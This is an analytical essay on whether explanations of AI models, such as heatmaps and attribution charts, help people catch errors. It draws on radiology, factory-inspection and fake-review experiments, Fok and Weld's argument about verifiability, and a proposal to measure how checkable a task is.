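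A heatmap that highlights snow could mislead a learner in two ways. It might be unfaithful because the classifier used the ears, or it might faithfully show that the classifier relies on snow, as some do. The learner picks up the same false rule in both cases, so making heatmaps more faithful would prevent only the first problem.

The usual three-condition experiment would miss this harm because it records the learner's answer while the correct advice is still on the screen. To detect it, researchers would have to test people again later without the model. The risk is probably greatest for students and trainees, who have the least knowledge to check a bad explanation against.

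### Can the reader check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer the main reply to the discouraging results. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) summarizes their survey as finding that explanations mostly fail to make a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone, unless the explanation helps the person verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze helps in this way, because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. But if a chart shows that an applicant's debts led to a loan refusal, the loan officer still cannot tell whether the applicant would have repaid. If many experiments used tasks like the loan decision, their poor results are weak evidence about explanations that people can check.

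The factory experiment fits this account well. The fake hotel reviews do too, because no highlighted word can prove that the writer never stayed at the hotel.

Heatmaps did not lead the radiologists to reject more of the wrong advice, although they could look at a highlighted patch of lung as easily as a worker could look at a component. The model's published accuracy implies that two of its five mistakes were X-rays with lesions that it had missed. To catch those, a radiologist had to search the whole image rather than check a marked spot. But the factory model also missed two defects, and the workers with heatmaps still caught nearly all of its mistakes. The picture of a faultless board may have made it easier for them to search the rest of the board.

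Jabbour's experiment is the hardest to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument, because its heatmaps revealed the model's fault and clinicians were still misled. A defender could answer that the heatmaps revealed a bad reason but did not let anyone verify the diagnosis. That distinction is fair, but it leaves visual explanations with a much smaller role. Attribution charts and saliency maps show what a model used, which shows whether the answer is right only in some tasks, such as finding a missing component.

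The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers call a task uncheckable whenever explanations fail to help, because then no result could count against the theory. They could avoid this by measuring checkability first. One group would see cases with the model's answers and explanations, be told that some answers were wrong, and have unlimited time to find the errors. If the group could not find them, busy doctors should not be expected to either. If doctors under normal working conditions missed errors that the group had found, the likely causes would be time, attention or training.
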